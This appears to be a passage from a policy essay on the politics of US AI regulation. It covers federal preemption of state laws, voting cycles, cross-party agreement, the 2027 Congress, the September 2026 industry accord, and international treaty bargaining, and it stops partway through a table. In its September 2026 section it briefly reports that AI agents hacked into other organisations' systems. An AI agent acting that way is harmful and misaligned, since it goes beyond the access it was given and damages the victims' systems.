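*Preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters for AI because the states have acted while Congress has not. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

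Obernolte and Trahan have changed their approach to preemption twice. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a draft they published in June 2026 would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, blocks fewer laws but has no end date. States could not impose new obligations on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting concerning catastrophic risk. They could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own agencies. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets, including New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores wrote.

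Blocking state laws could leave some AI companies with no required audit. A company that trained a model above the threshold but spent only $900 million on AI would be too small for the federal audit, and no state could require one.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let state laws stand if they were more protective than the federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which laws are more protective. Suppose a state made companies publish their safety tests so that outsiders could check them, while federal law let companies keep the tests secret so that criminals couldn't learn from them. Supporters of each rule could say theirs was more protective.

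People who all want safety rules disagree about whether federal law should preempt state law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a discussion in Washington on 1 December at which a Republican state legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate agreed that AI needs more oversight. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but let states deal with fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He criticised the three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who runs a trade association, wanted one national standard. He complained that some laws make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do it. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest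 state protections, and thought ordinary legal rules could then settle any direct conflicts.

Someone whose only concern is catastrophe could support or oppose federal preemption of state AI laws. A disaster would not stop at a state border, and one expert federal agency might do better than fifty small ones. Congress can also offer preemption to industry in return for accepting audits. But if the federal rules were weak, or an administration declined to enforce them, no state could step in. Her choice may depend on who she expects to run the federal government.

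Some conservatives dislike preemption because it takes power from the states. Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, called it a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. The block would not have replaced state laws with federal safety rules, so the vote doesn't show how many senators would accept preemption in exchange for a serious federal law.

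### How a bill with majority support can die

A simple hypothetical example shows how preemption could sink a popular law. A legislature has three options:

- F: a federal safety law that leaves states free to add to it
- P: the same law with preemption
- N: no federal law

Three blocs of equal size rank three options: a federal law that keeps state protections (F), no federal law (N), and a federal law that overrides state rules (P). The states bloc wants a federal law but would rather have none than lose state protections (F > N > P). The hands-off bloc wants no federal law, but if there has to be one, it wants that law to spare companies from state rules (N > P > F). The uniformity bloc wants a single national standard but thinks any federal law is better than none (P > F > N).

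| Choice | States bloc | Hands-off bloc | Uniformity bloc | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F or N | F | N | F | F wins 2–1 |
| N or P | N | N | P | N wins 2–1 |
| P or F | F | P | P | P wins 2–1 |

Every option loses a majority vote to one of the others, a kind of cycle that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The legislators are answering two questions at once, whether there should be a federal law and whether the states may go beyond it, so their views don't fit on a single line from less regulation to more.

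Suppose a committee sends F to the floor, where it would pass in a straight vote against N. A member of the hands-off bloc then proposes an amendment to add preemption. Legislatures usually vote on amendments first, so members choose between P and F, and P wins with the votes of the hands-off and uniformity blocs. The final vote is between P and N. The states bloc abandons the bill and the hands-off bloc votes against it, as it always intended to, so N wins even though two-thirds of the legislature preferred F to N.

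The hands-off bloc has voted sincerely every time, though it would have voted the same way if it had been trying to sabotage the bill. The uniformity bloc could have saved the bill by voting against its favourite option, which would have given it F, its second choice, instead of N, its last. But its members would have had to explain to business supporters why they had voted against preemption. Party leaders could also forbid the amendment, but then whoever set the rules for the debate would effectively choose the outcome.

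Greater fear of the danger could break the deadlock. If the states bloc came to prefer even a law with preemption to no federal law, its ranking would become F > P > N. P would then beat both F and N and become law. So a shared sense of danger can help opponents agree on a remedy even if it doesn't change their first choices, because it makes them more willing to accept their second choice.

Nobody has asked members of Congress to rank these three options, so the example shows only that such a failure is possible. But the example is close to the real choices, since Trahan's November proposal resembles F and the July text resembles P.

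### Agreeing without the same reasons

People can support the same law for different reasons. In 1995, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term *incompletely theorised agreement* for cases in which people agree on an outcome but not on the theory behind it. Judges may agree that a landlord broke the law even though one cares about economic efficiency and another about fairness. They leave that dispute unresolved because they can decide the case without resolving it.

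Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied this idea to AI policy in 2021. Some specialists focused on existing harms, such as biased software, and others on much more powerful future systems. The two camps often treated each other as rivals. Stix and Maas proposed that the camps work together on selected policies both had reason to want, while keeping their own views of what mattered most.

Political opponents could plausibly agree to require a kill switch. One legislator may fear a rogue superintelligence, another may fear foreign hackers taking over an American system, and a third may want a company to be able to stop a chatbot that gives children dangerous advice. All three can vote for the same clause, but their reasons will matter again when the clause needs interpreting. The legislator who fears superintelligence will want it to cover systems that a company uses only internally, while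 the one concerned with children has little reason to care about those.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how people with different religions and philosophies could live under the same basic institutions. He described a deeper kind of agreement, an *overlapping consensus*, in which each group supports those institutions for moral reasons drawn from its own beliefs. A Christian might support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless to God, while an atheist might support it because people should run their own lives.

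Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while neither side is strong enough to break it. His example was toleration between sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants. Each side still thought a ruler should uphold the true religion, so either might have stopped tolerating the other once it had the power. A useful test of an agreement is therefore whether a group would keep it after becoming much stronger.

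Rawls was writing about constitutions, and a law on AI is much smaller in scope, but his test still applies to rules about who may use very powerful systems. A party that supports limits on the president's use of AI while in opposition may lose interest in them after winning the White House. If it does, its earlier support was only part of a truce. A truce can still be worth having, and Rawls thought one could grow into a real consensus as people got used to living under it and came to value it for its own sake.

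### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known attempt at such an agreement is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to national security and human extinction, so people could sign for very different reasons.

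Besides Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, the statement's signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been America's most senior military officer; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Prince Harry; and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Pope on AI. The neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. Few political statements have had such a wide range of supporters. But famous people who choose to sign a statement aren't a representative sample of their parties, and most of them gave up very little by signing.

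The Statement fits Sunstein's idea only in part. The signatories agreed on a conclusion without agreeing on the reasons, but the conclusion was rather abstract. Sunstein distinguished agreement on a particular outcome from agreement on a general principle whose consequences remain open. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, for example, but that doesn't settle their disputes about abortion or euthanasia. The Statement is closer to agreement on a principle, because it leaves these matters open:

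- which systems count as superintelligence, and who decides
- whether companies may build systems just short of it
- how many scientists make a broad consensus, and which country's public has to approve
- who enforces the prohibition, and whether it covers armies
- what to do if another country refuses to take part

Supporters have read the Statement in different ways. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, wrote that it was not a ban in the usual sense and simply proposed requiring adequate safety measures. Senator Sanders has used it to justify a much more drastic measure, a bill he introduced in March 2026 to halt the construction of AI data centres. According to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data…*, the bill's findings cite the Statement. He describes the ban in his later bill on superintelligence as permanent, while the Statement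 would allow scientists and the public to end it.

Nobody can yet say whether the Statement passes Rawls's test, because none of the signatories has had to give up a superintelligence within reach. Bannon wants to deny China American chips and capital. If that worked and only the United States could build a superintelligence, he and other nationalists who signed would have to choose between the prohibition and a huge advantage over China. Those who signed because they think a superintelligence would kill everyone should find it easy to keep the prohibition, but those who signed mainly because they dislike the companies now building it might accept a project run by a government they trusted.

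Even so, the Statement was useful because it made it harder for either party to dismiss worry about superintelligence as the other side's idea. A Republican politician who shared the worry could point to Bannon and Beck, and a Democrat could point to Rice. The Statement was a reasonable agreement on an aim. The signatories put off deciding which policy to use and who would enforce it, probably because fewer people would have signed a statement that specified either.

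### One cause or several

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares want to keep the coalition against superintelligence as wide as possible, without requiring its members to agree on anything else. Some people would prefer a simpler message against all AI, including AI art and robotic weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would drive away people who would help stop superintelligence but who like AI art or favour military drones. They don't object to people working on those other issues, only to making them a condition of membership.

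Most voters worry more about AI's effects on their own lives than about extinction. Extinction was the weakest theme in message tests, while jobs and children did best, and data centres helped make AI an issue in the midterm elections. A campaign that talks only about superintelligence may stay small, however welcoming it is. Axios notes that data centres have also brought Sanders and Bannon together. Some new members of Congress combine the issues. William Lawrence, a Democrat from Michigan, centred his campaign on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development.

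Whether an extra cause helps depends on how many people it attracts and how many it drives away. Suppose 55 of 100 legislators support a ban on superintelligence. If campaigners add a halt to data centres, 12 of the 55 leave because their districts want the investment and 8 others join, so the ban keeps a bare majority of 51 but has four fewer supporters than before. If they add protection for children instead, 2 leave and 15 join, for a total of 68. (All these numbers are invented.)

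People who join for another cause may also leave once they get what they wanted. Hawley's GUARD Act on children and AI companions has 12 co-sponsors, eight Democrats and four Republicans, according to Reason. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, Crowell & Moring reports. Legislators who care mainly about children or electricity bills can therefore get much of what they want without voting on superintelligence.

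Sanders's data-centre bill shows the risk of putting many causes into one law. It would halt construction until Congress set rules on safety, jobs, utility costs, pollution and labour standards. In April it had no Senate co-sponsors, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026). Comparing it with the GUARD Act isn't entirely fair, since stopping construction nationwide would cost far more than restricting chatbots for children.

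Political causes are easier to combine in a law that only gathers information than in a ban, where every extra clause takes something away from someone. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require the Department of Energy to look for loss of control and for damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets. A senator who cares about only one of these gives up little by having the department study the rest.

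Yudkowsky and Soares's advice is therefore better for writing laws than for recruiting supporters. Campaigners can talk to parents about chatbots and to town residents about data centres, back separate bills on each, and still ask everyone to support a short bill on superintelligence. This takes more work than campaigning for a single package, and some of the allies will not support the superintelligence bill in return.

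In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans, according to Reason. He would still have to define the term, which the longer bill uses once without defining. Companies already use AI for much of their research, so the definition would determine whether the bill stopped a future danger or much of their current work.

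## What it takes to turn cross-party support into law

In the United States, a federal AI bill with majority support can still fail, because opponents can block it at any of several stages. A committee chair has to take it up, and the leaders of each chamber have to give it time on the floor. In the Senate, 60 of the 100 members usually have to agree to end debate. The president then has to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

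### Polarisation and stalemate

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained how these hurdles let a few people decide what becomes law. For example, suppose AI rules run from 0, no federal law, to 10, a complete ban. Each politician has a favourite point on this scale and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Someone whose favourite is 2 would therefore prefer any bill below 4 to no law.

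On a scale of strictness where 0 is current law, each politician prefers whichever option is closer to their favourite. Fifty-six senators want strict rules, but ending debate takes 60 votes, so they need four of the other 44. If the fourth most willing of those has a favourite of 2, the Senate can pass any bill below 4. A president whose favourite is 1 will sign only bills below 2. To override a veto, supporters need eleven senators from the other side and enough members of the House. If the least willing members they need have a favourite of 1.5, Congress can override a veto of any bill below 3. The strictest possible law is therefore just under 3, although most members want much stricter rules.

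If the minority party moves away from the majority, the favourites might fall to 0.5 for the fourth senator, 0.2 for the last people needed for an override, and 0 for the president. The president will then sign nothing, and Congress can override him only on bills below 0.4. Almost nothing can pass, even though none of the 56 has changed her mind.

Even so, this model predicts a very mild law rather than none, as long as the people who can block a bill want some rules. Congress hasn't passed even a mild law on frontier AI, possibly because some of those people want no law, supporters are split over preemption, or leaders are keeping bills off the floor.

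Political scientists disagree about how much party conflict reduces what Congress gets done. David Mayhew counted important laws from 1946 to 1990 and found about as many under divided government as when one party held both Congress and the presidency. Sarah Binder objected that a count of laws doesn't account for how many problems Congress faced. She listed issues raised in *New York Times* editorials, calculated the share Congress failed to resolve, and found that this share was higher when Congress had fewer moderates. More recently, James Curry and Frances Lee found that most new laws still pass with substantial support from the minority party, since the majority seldom achieves anything important alone.

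Lee also found that in Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, senators divided more sharply by party once a president had taken up an issue, even when the issue had little to do with left and right. A president who campaigns for or against AI rules may therefore make it harder to win the last few votes from the other party.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, counting independents such as Sanders who sit with them. They will also hold at least 260 of the 435 House seats, after a recount in Minnesota on 3 December confirmed one of their wins, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Two Louisiana seats go to run-offs on 12 December, and Republicans are the favourites in both. The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats stay united.

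| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The election removed some obstacles. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, could lose 42 Democratic votes and still pass a bill. Maria Cantwell of Washington is in line to replace Ted Cruz of Texas as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), and she wants strong federal standards with independent testing.

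Democrats also have reasons to delay. Their plan for the first hundred days focuses on the cost of living and on investigating the administration, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take business away from their own committees, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over a challenger who had backed a joint AI committee. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports one.

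The large House majority could even make the FRONTIER Act harder to pass in the Senate. Lori Trahan may go ahead with a revised bill without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, whose vote she doesn't need in the House. He hasn't yet agreed to her changes, which include audits of work on recursive self-improvement. But the bill would still need votes from four Republican senators, and they might be warier of it if Obernolte had abandoned it.

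A new House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, could help keep such partnerships going. Two Democrats and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, lead it, and more than two dozen members have joined. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to investigate AI failures quickly and brief Congress on their causes. That could be useful if a serious accident gave legislators a few weeks to agree on a response.

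A veto is much harder to overcome than the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he later suggested he might work with Democrats on healthcare, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Congress has overridden fewer than one in ten regular vetoes. It overrode Trump only once in his first term, on the annual defence bill, which members of both parties considered essential.

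Legislators can attach other measures to such a bill, since a president can't veto one clause without rejecting the whole bill. In November 2026, Jeffries and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, both supported adding chip export limits to the defence bill. Legislators could add AI safety rules in the same way. But party leaders negotiate the final text largely in private, so they can also drop a clause without a public vote.

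### Ninety-nine votes against a moratorium

The Senate's July 2025 vote against blocking state AI laws is probably the strongest example of cross-party agreement on AI in Congress. Under the rejected proposal, part of Trump's tax and spending bill, states that regulated AI during the next ten years would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Seventeen Republican governors publicly opposed it, according to the Cobb County Courier.

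Senate rules let a simple majority pass certain budget bills, but only if their provisions mainly concern money. Tying the moratorium to federal funds helped it fit those rules. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a shorter, five-year version with Cruz, but she withdrew her support and moved to delete the whole provision. Cruz voted with her, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep the provision.

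Senators had different reasons to delete the moratorium. Blackburn wanted to preserve protections for children and for musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. Cantwell objected to weakening state consumer protection. Other Republicans thought the federal government shouldn't tell states what they could regulate. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it, so the 99 votes to delete it overstate how many senators opposed it.

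The senators who opposed the moratorium on state AI laws also didn't have to agree on what should replace it. Suppose five groups of 20 senators each want a different AI law, but all prefer existing state laws to a moratorium. A motion to delete the moratorium would get 100 votes because it leaves those laws in place, while each group's own bill would start with 20. To enact a law, the groups have to settle on a single text, and some have to accept clauses they dislike.

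Late in 2025, Republican leaders considered using the defence bill for another attempt to override state AI laws, but dropped the idea. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that told federal officials to challenge some of these laws in court and to consider withholding certain funds from states with laws the administration opposed. The order exempted areas such as child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to act.

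In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework whose requests included protecting children, preventing electricity costs from surging and respecting intellectual property, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Congress hasn't enacted the framework. In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to prohibit preemption of state AI laws, and WilmerHale considers a broad federal override of those laws unlikely. So the coalition of July 2025 can still block an override, but nobody has turned it into a majority for a particular federal safety law.

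### September 2026

The events of September 2026 were an unusually good test of the argument from shared humanity. AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly voiced fears about human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for leading companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were less worried about runaway AI.

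A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, so companies that meant what they said had a reason to want a rule for everyone. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were ready to write one, and pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their testing bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a letter in which they argued that the hacks had removed any doubt about what such agents could do and that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

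The leaders who decided which bills got a vote were less interested. Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves and feared America would lose its edge over China. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would advance. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw nothing ready for a vote. The day after Trump's hoax posts, several Republican senators said that colleagues had barely discussed AI at their weekly policy lunch, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

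Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to take the lead on regulation before Congress turned some of its rules into law. Jeffries pointed to Trahan's work, though some Democrats disliked her bill's limits on state laws. No bill had enough support to pass. The House then recessed for six weeks, until after the election.

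Crises have helped recent Congresses pass bipartisan laws. Solender cites $1.2 trillion for infrastructure, $280 billion for semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades, all from the Congress that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Congress can move quickly, as it did when it passed the gun law about a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. But President Biden wanted to sign all three laws. In September 2026, the president denied that there was a crisis, and legislators who accepted the danger hadn't agreed on a bill to send him.

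The month's events therefore counted against the argument as a prediction. A shared fear brought some opponents together, but they couldn't schedule a vote. This was only a few weeks, though, and the White House soon gave something to supporters of regulation who had got nothing from Congress.

### What the companies signed

On the morning of 29 September, Trump promised never to stifle AI's growth. After lunch with technology executives, he signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and with OpenAI's president. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Under its four "layers of controls and audits", each company training and deploying frontier models should have:

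- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the controls as well
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them

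The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says that, in time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't set penalties or name an agency to supervise the companies. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it also doesn't define an independent auditor or require anyone to publish the audit results. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, then keep a bad report private. The accord also leaves open what the board should do about a serious problem, such as whether to stop a training run.

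Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord's wording with agreements that the author's team negotiated for the government committee that reviews foreign investments. Those agreements had to be verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" they "should" adopt the four layers, and the author notes that nobody could prove a company had broken such a statement. A later, firmer sentence describes each company as committed to the controls whether or not the law requires them, but it sets no deadline.

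The choice of outside auditors was still a real change for the administration. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials had distrusted many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. Trump had also put his name to a document about controlling the danger two weeks after calling it a hoax. The approaching election probably helped bring about the change. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, nevertheless called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" (Common Dreams, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*, 2026).

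The administration has since given the accord some structure. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
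|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

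The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, but outsiders will soon be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, which they couldn't have done with the September text alone.

The accord could make a law either easier or harder to pass. Opponents of a law can cite it as proof that the companies are already dealing with the problem. Supporters can propose a bill that makes the four layers compulsory and sets standards for auditors. Companies that have promised to do this would find the bill awkward to oppose, and Trump has already signed language that allows for it. The bill might well attract four Republican senators, but it would do little to satisfy people who think that no company should build a superintelligence, however good its auditors are.

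### Going through the states

Opponents have fewer chances to stop a bill in a state where one party controls the legislature and the governor's office. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill by the same legislator, Scott Wiener, so a politician's own party can still block a bill. SB 53's passage is weak evidence that the parties can agree, because Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers and didn't need Republican votes.

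New York's RAISE Act is better evidence. The state Senate passed it by 58 votes to 1 in June 2025, and the Assembly by 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 seats in the Senate and 103 in the Assembly, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican members of the Assembly voted for it. But Republicans were in the minority, and it is easy to vote for a popular bill that will pass anyway. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since adopted similar rules.

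Republican-led states have mostly regulated how people use AI rather than how companies build the most powerful systems. In 2024, Tennessee's legislature voted unanimously to protect musicians and others from AI imitations of their voices. Texas has banned AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or crime, and Utah has set rules for mental-health chatbots. These laws show that Republican legislators are willing to regulate AI companies, but they may not vote for audits or limits on superintelligence.

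State laws can still have national effects. Several leading developers are based in California, and when the state requires a company to publish a safety framework, everyone can read it. Companies facing different rules in different states may also accept a federal law they would otherwise fight. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that pressure from the states was one reason she was growing more optimistic about the next Congress.

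No U.S. state can negotiate a treaty with China, and a state that banned the training of very powerful models might send the work elsewhere. States could also make AI regulation look more partisan. Democrats gained full control of six more states in the 2026 elections and will hold 30 governorships, according to Lau and colleagues. If those states pass most of the new rules for frontier developers, Republican voters could come to see the rules as Democratic policy, even though many Republicans voted for New York's.

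### When power changes hands

A president can issue or revoke an executive order without a vote in Congress. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office in January 2025.

Seventeen months later, Trump signed an order that revived government review of powerful models before their release. A draft had given the government 90 days for the review, but the final version allowed 30 after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Newsday reports that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had to redo something it had "hastily dismantled". A growing danger may push presidents of either party towards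 similar rules, but 17 months was a long gap given how much AI improved in that time.

An agency can sometimes outlast the executive order that gave it work. Biden's AI Safety Institute still exists, though it has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale expects Democrats to ask how changes in the center's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

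A statute is much harder to remove, because its opponents have to get a repeal through the House, the Senate and the president's office. Even in the model with numbers from 0 to 10, a mild law that had passed would be difficult to repeal if the parties later moved apart. Other countries offer less protection against repeal. A British government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can pass an AI law quite easily, but its successor can repeal it just as easily.

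American statutes can also be undone. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal domestic programmes created since 1971 and found that Congress was more likely to cut or end a programme when the balance between the parties had changed a lot since its creation. But Colorado repealed and replaced its 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems while Democrats still controlled the state.

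In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik argued that reforms last when businesses and other groups adapt to them and then have a reason to defend them. Compulsory audits might create such groups, since auditing firms would want to keep the work and companies that had paid for good controls wouldn't want careless competitors to avoid the same expense. A ban on superintelligence would have fewer defenders of this kind, and the companies it stopped would have a lasting reason to lobby against it.

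A president who can't repeal a law can still decline to enforce it. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model, and the president appoints the secretary. A law could reduce this weakness by letting state attorneys general enforce it too, as the 26 who wrote to Congress want. Companies would then complain that fifty offices were interpreting the same rule.

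If emergency powers lapse unless Congress renews them, a president can't keep them indefinitely by vetoing their repeal. But opponents of regulation could end them by doing nothing, which is much easier than winning a vote to repeal them. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, in 2017, yet its enhanced tax credits later ended because Congress let them expire. A law on superintelligence could make basic duties such as audits and incident reports permanent, and put an end date only on the powers that a president might abuse.

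## How domestic polarisation affects agreement between countries

An American law on superintelligence would not bind a laboratory in Shanghai or Abu Dhabi, so Premise 5 also requires governments to agree with each other. Each government has to satisfy people at home who may care more about beating their political opponents than about a treaty.

### Negotiating at two tables

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiations as a *two-level game*. A negotiator bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and with legislators, officials, companies and voters at another. A country's *win-set* is Putnam's term for the deals that would win enough domestic support to be approved. Two countries can agree only on a deal that is in both win-sets.

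Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They lowered their demand to seven visits a year but feared that the Senate would reject a treaty with fewer. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three and said he had struggled to get his colleagues to accept even that. The two governments couldn't agree on a number, so they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground. The Senate approved that treaty by 80 votes to 19.

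A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that Congress would never accept the other side's terms. If it becomes too small, no deal is possible. Putnam also distinguished between a government that breaks its word because it gains by doing so and one that meant to keep its word but couldn't get the deal approved at home. He called the second case *involuntary defection*. Xi Jinping could trust an American president's intentions and still doubt that the president could get a deal approved.

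Xi has no opposition party to win over, but China's interests also conflict. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thinks Beijing fears that American firms will develop powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. Beijing therefore has a reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication. But it also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it will probably pursue both rules and faster development.

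### What polarisation does to a promise

Rachel Myrick's experiment on warnings about China tested whether foreign threats unite the parties. Her book *Polarization and International Politics* (2025) examines how polarisation affects foreign policy. Many scholars believe democracies have three advantages in foreign affairs: their policies stay fairly stable when leaders change, adversaries believe their signals, and allies can rely on their commitments. All three depend on voters and legislators punishing leaders who make reckless promises or fail to keep their word.

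Myrick (2026) explains in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* that polarisation weakens the punishment presidents face for breaking international agreements. Voters come to care more about getting the policy they want than about how their country enters or leaves agreements, and a divided Congress is less able to check the president. Presidents then make and break commitments alone when it suits them.

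Myrick's doctoral thesis, *Partisan polarization and international politics* (2021), compared countries using data on the foreign policy positions of leaders in 55 democracies from 1945 to 2015. She also ran an experiment before the 2024 US election in which 4,000 Americans read about imaginary crises with an adversary. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half Donald Trump. People tended to approve of a policy when their own party's president adopted it and disapprove when the other party's president did, and this tendency was stronger among strong partisans.

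The experiment supports one step in the argument, that voters are poor judges of a president they love or hate. It doesn't test whether foreign governments notice this and trust America less as a result.

Myrick's example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. In theory, Republican opposition should have helped Barack Obama's negotiators demand better terms. But Republicans were preparing for a presidential primary and gained by openly contradicting the White House. Senator Tom Cotton and 46 colleagues wrote to Iran's leaders that a later president could reverse the deal. Some in the White House had expected moderate Republicans to support the deal, but none in the Senate did, and Trump withdrew in 2018, as the senators had warned a later president could. This is only one case, and critics had other objections to the deal, such as that it didn't cover missiles.

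Such a warning can deter the other side from agreeing. Suppose China would lose 5 units of value by closing a data centre and gain 1 unit for each year of American restraint in return. It would gain 10 units if the agreement lasted ten years, but only 2 if the next president abandoned it after two. Closing the data centre would be worthwhile only if China thought the agreement had more than a 37.5 per cent chance of lasting the ten years. The two sides could avoid this problem by trading small steps, each reciprocated immediately, but some steps, such as destroying a factory or revealing a secret, are hard to divide or undo.

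Myrick finds that American parties are less divided over foreign policy than parties in several other democracies, including South Korea and Taiwan. These two make many of the advanced chips that AI depends on, so divisions between their parties could also affect an international agreement.

### Sixty-seven senators

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Four votes show how much the result can vary.

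| Treaty | Year | For | Against | Votes needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
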